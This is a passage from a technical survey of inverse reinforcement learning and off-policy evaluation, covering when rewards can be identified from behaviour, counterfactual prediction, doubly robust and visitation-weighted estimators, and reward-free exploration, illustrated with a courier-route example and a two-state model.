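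The two fields interpret the noise differently. In machine learning, the demonstrator receives a bonus at each step equal to λ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. In economics, the demonstrator always picks the best action, but each action has an extra payoff that varies between occasions and that the analyst cannot see. If these extra payoffs follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the two interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

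Under either interpretation, Q includes the future bonuses or extra payoffs as well as the rewards. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves every probability unchanged, so analysts cannot infer the scale of the reward from behaviour. They usually set λ to 1 and so measure rewards in units of noise.

### One free number per state

Let f(s, a) be the reward and v(s) the value of being in state s, meaning the expected discounted total of rewards and bonuses from then on. Taking logarithms of the choice formula gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s). The action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]. Combining the two equations gives

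f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s).

With unlimited data an analyst knows the policy and the transition probabilities, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state. For any choice of v, the formula gives a reward f that makes the observed policy noisily optimal and has v as its value function. They prove this by bounding the gap between the values that f produces and the chosen v. The largest gap is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive, and a similar argument shows that the smallest cannot be negative.

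Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves one number per state undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity once the transitions and the discount factor are known.

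A small example shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose a demonstrator can take two actions in each of two states. "Stay" keeps it in the current state, and "go" moves it to the other one. The demonstrator chooses "stay" 80 per cent of the time in state 1 and 50 per cent in state 2. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The labels "low-stakes" and "high-stakes" refer to the size of the rewards for moving.

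| Reward for | Low-stakes, v = (0, 0) | High-stakes, v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in state 1 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Going from state 1 to state 2 | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Staying in state 2 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Going from state 2 to state 1 | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The high-stakes reward subtracts an extra 9 for entering state 2 and adds an extra 10 for leaving it one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting. These changes cancel, so a round trip from state 1 lowers the return by 2.23 under both rewards, and the demonstrator has the same reasons to make one.

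Adding v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] to a reward is called potential shaping. Along any trajectory, the discounted additions are v(s₀) − γv(s₁), then γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except v(s₀), which depends on where the trajectory starts and not on what the demonstrator does.

Now suppose that "go" stops working in state 2, so that both actions leave the demonstrator there. Under the low-stakes reward, the demonstrator still chooses "go" in state 1 with probability 20 per cent. It loses 0.69 per step in state 2, but the bonus for choosing at random is also 0.69, so being stuck there does not affect its choice in state 1. Under the high-stakes reward, the probability rises to over 99.9 per cent, because the demonstrator can now stay in state 2 and collect a reward of 9.31 each time it chooses "go". Those rewards are worth about 93 in total, far more than the 10.61 it loses by entering.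 Demonstrations from the original environment cannot show which prediction is right, however many there are.

### What narrows the set of rewards

Observing behaviour in different circumstances can supply the missing numbers. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but discount the future differently. The formula for f holds for both, each with its own v, and setting the two versions equal gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two situations differ in the right way, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Using two environments with different transitions can also work.

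In the example, observing a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would distinguish the two rewards. This demonstrator would still choose "go" in state 1 with probability 20 per cent under the low-stakes reward, but only 0.4 per cent under the high-stakes reward, because a refund that arrives one step later is worth half as much. Observing the original demonstrator after "go" had stopped working in state 2 would also distinguish them.

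Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition of Cao and colleagues into a test that an analyst can run on a matrix of transition probabilities. For two discount factors in one environment, it checks whether the actions differ enough in where they lead. The result is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transitions, so they also provide a version of the test for approximate transitions. The analyst still has to know both discount factors and be sure that the demonstrators have the same reward function.

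Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to recover the reward, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that evolves by itself, such as the weather or a stock index. For example, a courier may love sunshine, but the courier's driving will never show it because no choice of road affects the weather. However, Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data from several environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

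A deadline can also help, because each decision leaves less of the future to plan for. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose reward stays the same over time and whose final payoff the analyst knows. If the available actions can produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits to the states, the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches identifies the reward up to a constant. In the two-state example, observing how the demonstrator behaves with two decisions left and with one would be enough.

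The remaining option is to restrict the reward. If it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as travel time and tolls, the analyst only has to find the weights. Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. This can be false, as in the two-state example, which no such reward fits. The demonstrator's preference for staying in state 1 would mean that state 1 is more valuable than state 2, but the even split in state 2 would mean that they are equally valuable.

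Many economists instead fix the reward of one action at zero in every state. If "stay" has zero reward in the example, going from state 1 to state 2 must have a reward of −5.62, and going back must have a reward of 4.23. The calculation is exact, but the data provide no evidence that the reward for staying is zero.

All these calculations treat the discount factor as known. Hao and colleagues note that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99. They show that restrictions from economic theory can identify it instead, such as the assumption that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. They applied this method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, the discount factor had to lie between 0.681 and 0.848, below the usual range.

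The assumed γ can have a large effect on the inferred reward. In the two-state example with "stay" fixed at zero, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the inferred penalty for going to state 2 from 5.6 to 47.9.

### When the model of rationality is wrong

Each trip in the courier's log involves a single decision, so Q is the reward. Under noisy optimality, the highway's advantage is then λ log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39λ. If the courier cares only about punctuality, the highway must be the more punctual road, which is true in world B but false in world A.

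People depart from noisy optimality in known ways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention two examples. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, whereas psychologists find that people put extra weight on the immediate present and often care about risk. How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. A reward used only to train an imitator doesn't have to match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as the imitator behaves well, but a reward used to learn someone's preferences does.

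In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The logarithm in the formula for f illustrates how this can happen. If a demonstrator takes an action by accident once in 1,000 visits instead of once in 10,000, the behaviour is almost the same, but the inferred reward for that action rises by 2.3λ. More encouragingly, Chan and colleagues found in experiments that errors in the reward shrank as the behavioural model improved.

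Another approach is to infer the demonstrator's rationality from the data along with the reward, but three different descriptions then fit the log perfectly. In the first, the courier is in world B, values punctuality and has λ = 0.144. In the second, the courier is in world A and values punctuality, but has λ = −0.144 and so tends to pick the worse road. In the third, the courier is in world A, has λ = 0.144 and wants to be late. Each of these couriers would take the highway 80 per cent of the time.

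Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choosing the simplest explanation of a demonstrator's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. They split an explanation into a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the description. Another explanation is a perfectly rational planner whose reward is to do exactly what the demonstrator did. It needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it doesn't help us infer what the demonstrator wants.

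Choosing between such explanations requires an assumption about people's goals or mistakes that does not come from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties.

### Which predictions survive

Even if the demonstrator is noisily optimal, the reward remains ambiguous. But an analyst may only want to predict behaviour, and some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. The table shows how often the demonstrator in the two-state example would choose "go" in state 1 after various changes.

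| Change | Low-stakes reward (%) | High-stakes reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Add a toll of 1 to "go" in state 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove "go" from state 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cut the cost of "go" in state 1 by 10 per cent | 22 | 35 |
| Make "go" in state 2 lead back to state 2 | 20 | 99.9 |

Removing "go" from state 2 and making it lead back to state 2 both trap the demonstrator there, but only removing it gives a reliable prediction. The two rewards differ by an amount that is subtracted at one step and added back at a later one, so the difference cancels over any trajectory. Subtracting a further fixed amount or removing an action preserves this cancellation. But if "go" leads back to state 2, the demonstrator can collect the added amount again without another subtraction. A percentage cut also breaks the cancellation, because it shrinks the subtracted amount but not the amount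 added back.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out the conditions for nearly every change that economists study. For changes to payoffs alone, they prove that only three kinds give a unique prediction whatever the transitions are:

- adding amounts fixed in advance, which may differ between actions and states
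- multiplying every payoff by the same number
- adding the same amount to every payoff.

Predicting behaviour after other changes to payoffs requires special conditions on the transitions. Analysts can check the data for these conditions, which rarely hold for percentage subsidies. Prediction also fails, except in special cases, when analysts replace one group's payoffs with another's, as in a study of how minority workers would behave with white workers' preferences. Prediction works after an action is removed if the transitions of the remaining actions stay the same. It works after an action is added only if the new action's payoff and transitions are suitable mixtures of those already available.

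Changed transitions generally make behaviour unpredictable, except when the change affects only market conditions that the demonstrator can't influence and the analyst already knows how payoffs depend on those conditions. In that case, a firm's response to more volatile demand, for example, can be predictable if the assumed form of the payoffs is correct.

An additive change is also the only case in which the firm can use the courier's log without knowing which world it came from. Suppose a new toll lowers the reward for taking the highway by 1 in units of λ. Noisy optimality then predicts the highway's share will fall from 80 to 60 per cent, whether the courier likes the highway for its punctuality or for its wide lanes. The firm still needs to know how much the courier minds the toll, because the toll has to be expressed in the same units as the reward.

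### A firm, a field and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. They set the true entry cost at 9, the operating cost at 5.5 per period, and the scrap value on leaving at 10. They then estimated these values twice from the firm's behaviour, making a different standard assumption each time. The table shows the results for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

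| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Operating cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance with a 10 per cent subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value with a 10 per cent subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three models fit the original behaviour perfectly and predict the same response to the fixed subsidy. In the true model, a 10 per cent subsidy is also worth 0.9. But if the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the firm has less reason to enter, so the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain how often it enters. A 10 per cent subsidy on a negative cost acts as a tax, so the model predicts less entry.

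The same thing happens with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied farmland in several hundred US counties, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. The payoff depends on crop returns, which vary with the market, and on the cost of preparing the land, which depends on how long the field has been out of crops. Because returns vary, we can infer how strongly owners respond to them, but the preparation costs are ambiguous in the same way as the rewards in the two-state example.

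The researchers resolved the ambiguity in two ways. One estimate followed an earlier study by Scott in assuming that leaving a field out of crops involves no such costs. The other used farmland sale prices. The missing number for each state is the value of being in it, which the price of a field measures fairly directly if the land market works well enough. A statistical test based on these prices rejected Scott's assumption.

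Both estimates gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by about 0.57 per cent. The choice of assumption makes no difference here because a rise in returns acts like an additive change.

The model using land prices predicted that a tax on fertiliser would reduce cropland, while the model using Scott's assumption predicted an increase. Leaving land fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so the researchers modelled the tax as an extra cost of planting crops two years running, equal to a tenth of the benefit of a fallow year. With land prices, the average cost of planting was 1,229 dollars per acre straight after a crop and 1,119 after a fallow year, so resting the land had a benefit. Under Scott's assumption, the figures were 722 and 2,584, which made the benefit negative and turned the tax into a subsidy. The sizes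 of the changes are uncertain because the article gives the increase as 32 per cent in one place and 0.32 per cent in another.

### Why welfare is harder than behaviour

Governments often want to know whether a change would make people better off, as well as what they would do. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the data determine a change's effect on welfare, they also determine behaviour after the change, but the reverse is not always true.

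Doubling every payoff in the two-state example shows the difference. Under both rewards, the demonstrator would now choose "go" in state 1 about 4 per cent of the time. But the value of being in state 2 falls by 4.5 under the low-stakes reward and rises by 5.5 under the high-stakes reward. Behaviour depends only on how the actions compare, so it doesn't change when every option in a state gains the same amount of value. Welfare, however, depends on the total value, and doubling the payoffs also doubles the part of that total that cannot be inferred from the data.

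The effect on welfare is identified for additive changes to payoffs, so a fixed subsidy is much easier to assess than a percentage one. It is also identified for other changes if behaviour after the change is identified and at least one action's payoff and transitions stay unchanged.

Comparisons between policies are also safe if the environment is unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that an analyst can use log π(a | s) as the reward, which is the low-stakes choice, with v equal to zero everywhere. Any other reward that fits the data shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies are correct. In the example, staying in state 1 for ever is worth 9.5 more than starting there and moving back and forth for ever, under both rewards. The result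 holds only for the demonstrator's discount factor and the original transitions.

### Estimating rewards and values from limited data

So far the analyst has known the policy exactly. With a finite dataset, the analyst usually chooses the reward whose noisily optimal policy makes the recorded actions most likely. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a closely related method, which chooses the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy. The two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, and also with finite data if the environment is deterministic. When transitions are random, the second method is easier to compute because its optimisation problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optima.

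For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. No method can do substantially better in deterministic environments where the assumed form of the reward is correct. If the form is wrong, the guarantee still applies, but the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights, which need not reflect what the demonstrator wants. Errors in combinations of features that hardly affect behaviour also count for little in the error measure, and errors in combinations that do not affect it count for nothing, so faster learning does not remove the ambiguity in the reward.

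Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the value of a policy under the inferred reward and quantify the uncertainty in that estimate. The simplest method would fit the demonstrator's policy with a flexible model such as a neural network, take its logarithm as the reward and calculate the value of the policy of interest. Errors in the fitted policy would bias the result. The researchers add a correction that cancels the main effect of these errors, which makes valid confidence intervals possible without assuming a simple formula for the reward. Their theory requires the demonstrator to take every action with at least some minimum probability in every state, because the logarithm is unstable near zero.

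These intervals measure sampling error under the assumption of noisy optimality. For the courier's 100 trips, a standard 95 per cent interval for the highway's advantage is 0.90 to 1.88 in units of λ. With 10,000 trips in the same proportions, it narrows to between 1.34 and 1.44. If the trips took place in world A and the analyst reads the advantage as punctuality, the extra data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong road.

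## Estimating the value of a policy that was not followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another. For example, the firm may want to know how many parcels would arrive on time if the courier always took the side road. It could infer this from the courier's preferences only if the courier cares about punctuality, so recorded outcomes are safer to use. The courier took the side road on only 20 of the 100 trips, but the results of those trips are evidence of how the proposed policy would perform.

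Estimating a policy's value without following it is useful wherever trying it out is slow, costly or dangerous. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new clinical guideline, such as a scoring system for allocating liver transplants. A hospital can't adopt a guideline just to see what happens, but it has records of patients treated under the old one.

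Each record shows the outcome of only one action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that a doctor learns how a patient fared on the treatment given, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. The paper covers single decisions that do not affect later situations, which is also the courier's case.

### Three estimators

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the mix of actions in the log. Let π be the policy of interest and π_D the demonstrator's policy. The propensity is π_D(a | s), the probability that the demonstrator would take the recorded action. Each record gets the weight w = π(a | s)/π_D(a | s), and the estimate is the average weighted reward over the n records:

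Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ w(s, a) × r.

To evaluate "always side road", the firm gives each side-road trip a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each highway trip a weight of zero. For "always highway", side-road trips get a weight of zero and highway trips get 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Policy | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Always side road | 5 × 18/100 = 0.90 | 5 × 14/100 = 0.70 |
| Always highway | 1.25 × 56/100 = 0.70 | 1.25 × 72/100 = 0.90 |

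These estimates are correct on average over many logs, but an estimate from a single log can be far off. Suppose that in another 100 trips the courier took the side road 26 times and was on time for 23 of them. With a weight of 5, the estimated on-time rate is 1.15, which is impossible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-normalised version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 23/26, or 0.88. Capping the weights is also common, but a cap of 3 would lower the original estimate for world A from 0.90 to 0.54.

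The second estimator, a fitted reward model, predicts the reward from the state and action. The analyst averages the predictions r̂(s, a) over the actions that π would take. For the courier, the model is the on-time rate of each road. If the log also recorded weather and traffic, a model could predict the reward for rare combinations of road and conditions. But if the courier used the side road mostly on quiet mornings, a poor model might predict equally good results for that road in rush hour.

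The doubly robust estimator uses the model's prediction as a baseline and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ [r̂(s, π) + w(s, a) × (r − r̂(s, a))],

where r̂(s, π) is the average prediction over the actions that π takes in state s. The table shows what happens in world A, where the side road's true value is 0.90, if the firm wrongly predicts an on-time rate of 0.60 for that road or wrongly takes its propensity to be 0.4.

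| Inputs | Weighting | Fitted model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong prediction | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong propensity | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both wrong | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the error in the prediction and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. In the last row Δ is −0.30 and δ is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.15 too low. Because the errors multiply, the bias is zero if either input is accurate. With two bad inputs it can still be large: if the firm assumed a propensity of 0.05, the weight would be 20 and the estimate would be 1.80, much further from the truth than the model's 0.60.

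Combining the two methods also reduces random error. With 100 trips and a known propensity, the weighted estimate for the side road in world A has a standard error of 0.19. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.07 if the prediction is accurate and 0.09 if the prediction is 0.60.

Dudík, Langford and Li tested the methods on nine public classification datasets. They treated a classifier's answer as its action and, for each example, revealed only whether one randomly chosen answer was right. They had the full labels, so they could compare the estimates with each classifier's true error rate. Over 500 repetitions, the fitted model was much more biased than the other two methods, which used the exact propensities. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than those from plain weighting.

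### What the firm can calculate before it records any outcomes

Most of the work in these methods does not involve rewards.

| Step | Columns of the log it uses |
|---|---|
| Estimating propensities | States and actions |
| Calculating weights for a proposed policy | States and actions |
| Checking coverage | States and actions |
| Fitting the reward model | States, actions and rewards |
| Averaging weighted rewards or prediction errors | States, actions and rewards |

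Estimating propensities is the same task as behaviour cloning. If a clone gives the side road a probability of 0.2, then 0.2 is the denominator of the weight. The propensities are adequate only if the log includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

Weighting requires the demonstrator to have some chance of taking every action that π might take. If π sometimes uses a third road that the courier never used, π's value can only be narrowed to a range, even with reward labels. A policy that takes the side road 90 per cent of the time and the third road 10 per cent has a value between 0.81 and 0.91 in world A. The width of the range equals the probability that π takes the third road.

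A demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state provides no evidence about alternatives there. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that operators of systems that make single decisions often add a little randomness to their choices so that the logs can support later evaluations. This is harder with many possible actions. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, considers recommendation systems with thousands or millions of items. The chance of showing any particular item can be tiny, which makes its weight in the estimate enormous.

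The weights also show roughly how many useful records a log contains. A standard measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the courier's log, it is 80 for "always highway", 20 for "always side road" and 64 for a policy that splits trips evenly. The firm can therefore work out in advance which policies it could evaluate precisely if it recorded punctuality.

Several demonstrators together can cover more actions than any one of them does. Suppose a second courier makes 100 trips and always takes the side road. Pooling the two logs raises the propensity of the side road to 0.6 and lowers its weight from 5 to 1.67. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, recommend dividing by this pooled propensity. When the number of records from each demonstrator is fixed, the variance is never larger than when dividing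 by each demonstrator's own propensity. Pooling requires both couriers to face the same conditions and have the same chance of being on time on a given road.

An estimate can be imprecise even with good coverage, because outcomes may be noisy. Sun and colleagues train several reward models to separate two sources of uncertainty. Disagreement between the models indicates where more records would help, while the spread each model predicts reflects noise that more records would not remove. This is more informative than a coverage check, but it requires reward data.

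### Why no method can rank the roads without rewards

The weights in the table of weighted estimates are the same in worlds A and B. Only the on-time counts differ, and this difference reverses the ranking of the two roads. A short proof shows that any method would need these counts.

We consider any procedure that estimates J(π) from a log without rewards. It can use unlimited data, any model and its own random numbers. We then choose two worlds with the same starting states, transitions and demonstrator, but different rewards.

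1. The log has the same probability distribution in both worlds, because rewards affect neither the states nor the actions in it.
2. The procedure's estimate therefore also has the same distribution in both.
3. If J(π) differs by Δ between the worlds, no estimate can be closer than Δ/2 to both values.
4. In at least one world, the procedure therefore has an error of Δ/2 or more with probability at least one half.

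For "always side road", Δ is 0.2. An estimate of 0.80 would be wrong by 0.10 in both worlds, and moving it closer to the true value in one world would move it further from the true value in the other. Ranking is no easier, because a procedure that recommends the side road with probability q is right with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both.

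The same problem arises in every task with rewards between 0 and 1. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r changes the value of every policy from J(π) to H − J(π), which reverses every ranking without changing the log. The only exceptions are policies with identical visitation distributions, which have equal values whatever the reward. If two policies differ in how often they visit some state-action pair, rewarding only that pair would give them different values.

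The proof assumes that the demonstrator could have behaved the same way in both worlds. The conclusion does not apply to inverse reinforcement learning, because its assumptions about the demonstrator rule out identical behavior.

### What weaker information buys

With no information about outcomes, the value of each road, meaning its on-time rate, could be anything from 0 to 1. Partial information can narrow that range, even without a record for each trip. Suppose customers report that 74 of the 100 parcels arrived on time, but not which road each one took. Anywhere from none to all 20 of the side-road trips could have been on time, so that road's rate could still be anything from 0 to 1. The other 54 to 74 on-time trips used the highway, so its rate must be between 54/80 and 74/80.

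| What the firm knows besides the routes | Always side road | Always highway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 74 of 100 trips were on time | 0 to 1 | 0.675 to 0.925 |
| The same total, and the courier favours the better road | 0 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.925 |
| The outcome of each trip, in world A | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The total number of on-time trips narrows the range of possible on-time rates for the highway because most trips used it. The total distinguishes world A from world B, where 86 trips were on time, but it does not show which road is more reliable. A total of 86 would be consistent with any on-time rate from 0.30 to 1 for the side road and from 0.825 to 1 for the highway.

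The ranges are much narrower for policies close to the courier's own. By the total variation bound, a policy that takes the highway 75 per cent of the time has a value within 0.05 of the courier's 0.74. Considering how the 74 punctual trips could be split between the roads narrows the range further, to between 0.694 and 0.756. So the firm can predict the effect of a small change in routes fairly well without knowing which road is better.

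Assumptions about the demonstrator's skill give upper bounds on the value of other policies. If the demonstrator is optimal, no policy has a value above J(π_D), but computing this bound requires knowing how well the demonstrator did. Full optimality is a strong assumption for the courier, because an optimal courier would use both roads only if they were equally good, and each would then have a value of exactly 0.74. The third row of the table uses the milder assumption that the courier takes the better road more often. This assumption is false in world A, and the range it gives for the side road excludes the true value of 0.90.

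### Why long trajectories are harder

For a task with many steps, the direct extension of inverse propensity weighting is to weight whole trajectories. The weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w(τ) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_D(aₜ | sₜ).

The transition probabilities cancel because they do not depend on the policy. The analyst multiplies each trajectory's return by its weight and averages the results.

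These products can become very large. Jiang and Xie describe a task with one state and two actions, in which the demonstrator picks an action at random each time. If the policy being evaluated always takes the first action, each step that matches it has a ratio of 2 and every other step has a ratio of zero. Over 20 steps, a trajectory that matches throughout has a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million, but has only about a one in a million chance of occurring. With 10,000 trajectories, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them match and the estimate is zero, even though about half of the 200,000 logged steps record the reward for the first action.

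Jiang and Xie prove that if no ratio exceeds C, the error is at most proportional to √(Cᴴ/n). The method can still work if the policy is very close to the demonstrator's. With ratios of at most 1.05, their product over 20 steps is at most 2.7.

The method may fail without any sign of it in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 episodes in which the estimated variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance cannot fall in this way. The estimate fell because the trajectories that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the simulation.

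A simple improvement is to weight the reward at step t by only the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot have affected it. Yin and Wang (2020) include this version among the existing methods in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. Its weights can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Weighting visits instead of trajectories

The total reward depends only on how often a policy visits each state-action pair, so there is no need to match whole trajectories. The analyst can instead multiply each reward by a visitation ratio,

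wₜ(s, a) = dₜ(s, a) under π / dₜ(s, a) under π_D.

In the example with two actions, the ratio for the first action is 2 at every step and never grows.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the demonstrator moves clockwise 90 per cent of the time and the policy of interest moves anticlockwise 90 per cent of the time. In the long run, each spends equal time in every state, so the ratio depends only on the action. It is 9 for an anticlockwise move and 1/9 for a clockwise one, however long the task lasts.

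When there are few states, the analyst can find the visitation distribution of π by counting. The log's triples supply the transition probabilities, and the analyst then works forward from the starting states:

dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all states s and actions a.

Yin and Wang's method multiplies the resulting visit frequencies by the average recorded rewards and does not need the demonstrator's propensities. As the log grows, its error approaches the theoretical minimum for this setting.

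For large state spaces, Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, learn the ratios directly. If the weights are correct, the weighted log must look like one that π produced. In particular, the discounted visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. Written as an equation, this requires

average of w(s, a) × [f(s, a) − γ f(s′, π)] = (1 − γ) × average of f(s₀, π)

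for every test function f, where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions of π and s₀ is a starting state. The left-hand average runs over the log. The learning algorithm searches for weights that keep the largest violation of this equation small.

The analyst uses rewards only after the counting and the equation are finished, to multiply them by the weights. A log of triples without rewards is therefore enough to calculate the weights for any well-covered policy. Fitted Q-evaluation, a reward model for long tasks, instead needs rewards from the start. It begins with a guess for Q and repeatedly fits a new one to r + γ Q(s′, π), so the analyst must run it again if the reward changes. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this method can be heavily biased where coverage is poor.

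Visitation ratios require the recorded state to be Markov, whereas trajectory weights can work when the log shows only part of the state. The ratios can also be large if π often visits states that the demonstrator rarely visited. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses the method to estimate an AI agent's performance from operational logs, and notes that large weights can make the estimate imprecise at the available sample size.

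### When someone supplies the reward later

The impossibility proof no longer applies if someone provides a scoring function after data collection. Once each recorded state and action has a known score, we can't construct a second world with different rewards.

Suppose the courier's log also shows that 8 of the 80 highway trips and 10 of the 20 side-road trips passed a school. The city then announces a 2-euro charge for passing the school, on top of the 3-euro highway toll. "Always highway" would cost an estimated 3.20 euros per trip and "always side road" 1.00 euro, compared with 2.76 euros for the courier's actual routes. These figures are the same in worlds A and B.

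*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several situations of this kind. A regulator may need to judge a deployed system by several safety criteria after the data has been collected, or researchers may reanalyse a clinical trial for secondary endpoints not specified at the start. The reanalysis works only if the trial recorded the measurements those endpoints require.

### How much coverage a later reward requires

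In a task with many steps, the analyst also has to know where π would lead, so errors in the estimated transitions cause errors in its value. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, sketch how the two are related. Leaving out constants and other factors, the error in J(π) is at most about

Σ dₜ(s, a) / √Nₜ(s, a),

where dₜ is the visitation distribution of π and Nₜ(s, a) is the number of times the log contains that pair at step t. A visit to a pair with 100 records contributes ten times as much to this limit as a visit to a pair with 10,000. Pairs that π never visits contribute nothing, so a narrow log may be good enough for one policy and useless for another.

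Evaluating every policy is much more demanding. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study fixed logs with a known reward between 0 and 1 per step. They prove that any method based on estimated transitions needs on the order of

H²S / (d_m ε²)

episodes to evaluate all deterministic policies to within ε in the worst case. S is the number of states, and d_m is the share of steps that the log devotes to its rarest state-action pair. If that pair makes up one step in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the requirement is ten times as large. The log must also reach every state that some policy could reach. Demonstrations from a skilled driver are unlikely to meet this condition, because they contain few skids and no trips into a ditch.

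If the environment is still available, a learner can collect data for this purpose. In reward-free exploration, it acts without seeing any reward and receives the scoring function only afterward. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm uses artificial rewards to spread its visits across the environment. It then gathers trajectories with the resulting exploration policy and estimates the transitions from them.

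Ridel and Cohen prove that finding a near-optimal policy for any reward that might arrive takes on the order of H³S²A/ε² trajectories in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. Earlier algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, so little improvement is possible. If the reward will come from a limited list, the leading term falls to H³SA/ε². In an environment with 1,000 states, that is a reduction by a factor of about 1,000, so it helps to decide early which criteria might matter.

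Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, deal only with evaluation. Their learner chooses actions to estimate the values of several given policies, either for a list of rewards or for every reward between 0 and 1. They find that the amount of data needed depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward rather than the sum over all combinations, because the same transitions can be used for all of them. A combination is hard if the value of the next state varies widely, since a small error in a transition probability then has a large effect on the estimate. If every state and action earns the same reward, the transitions don't affect the value, so the learner needs no data.

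## What reward labels add to offline learning

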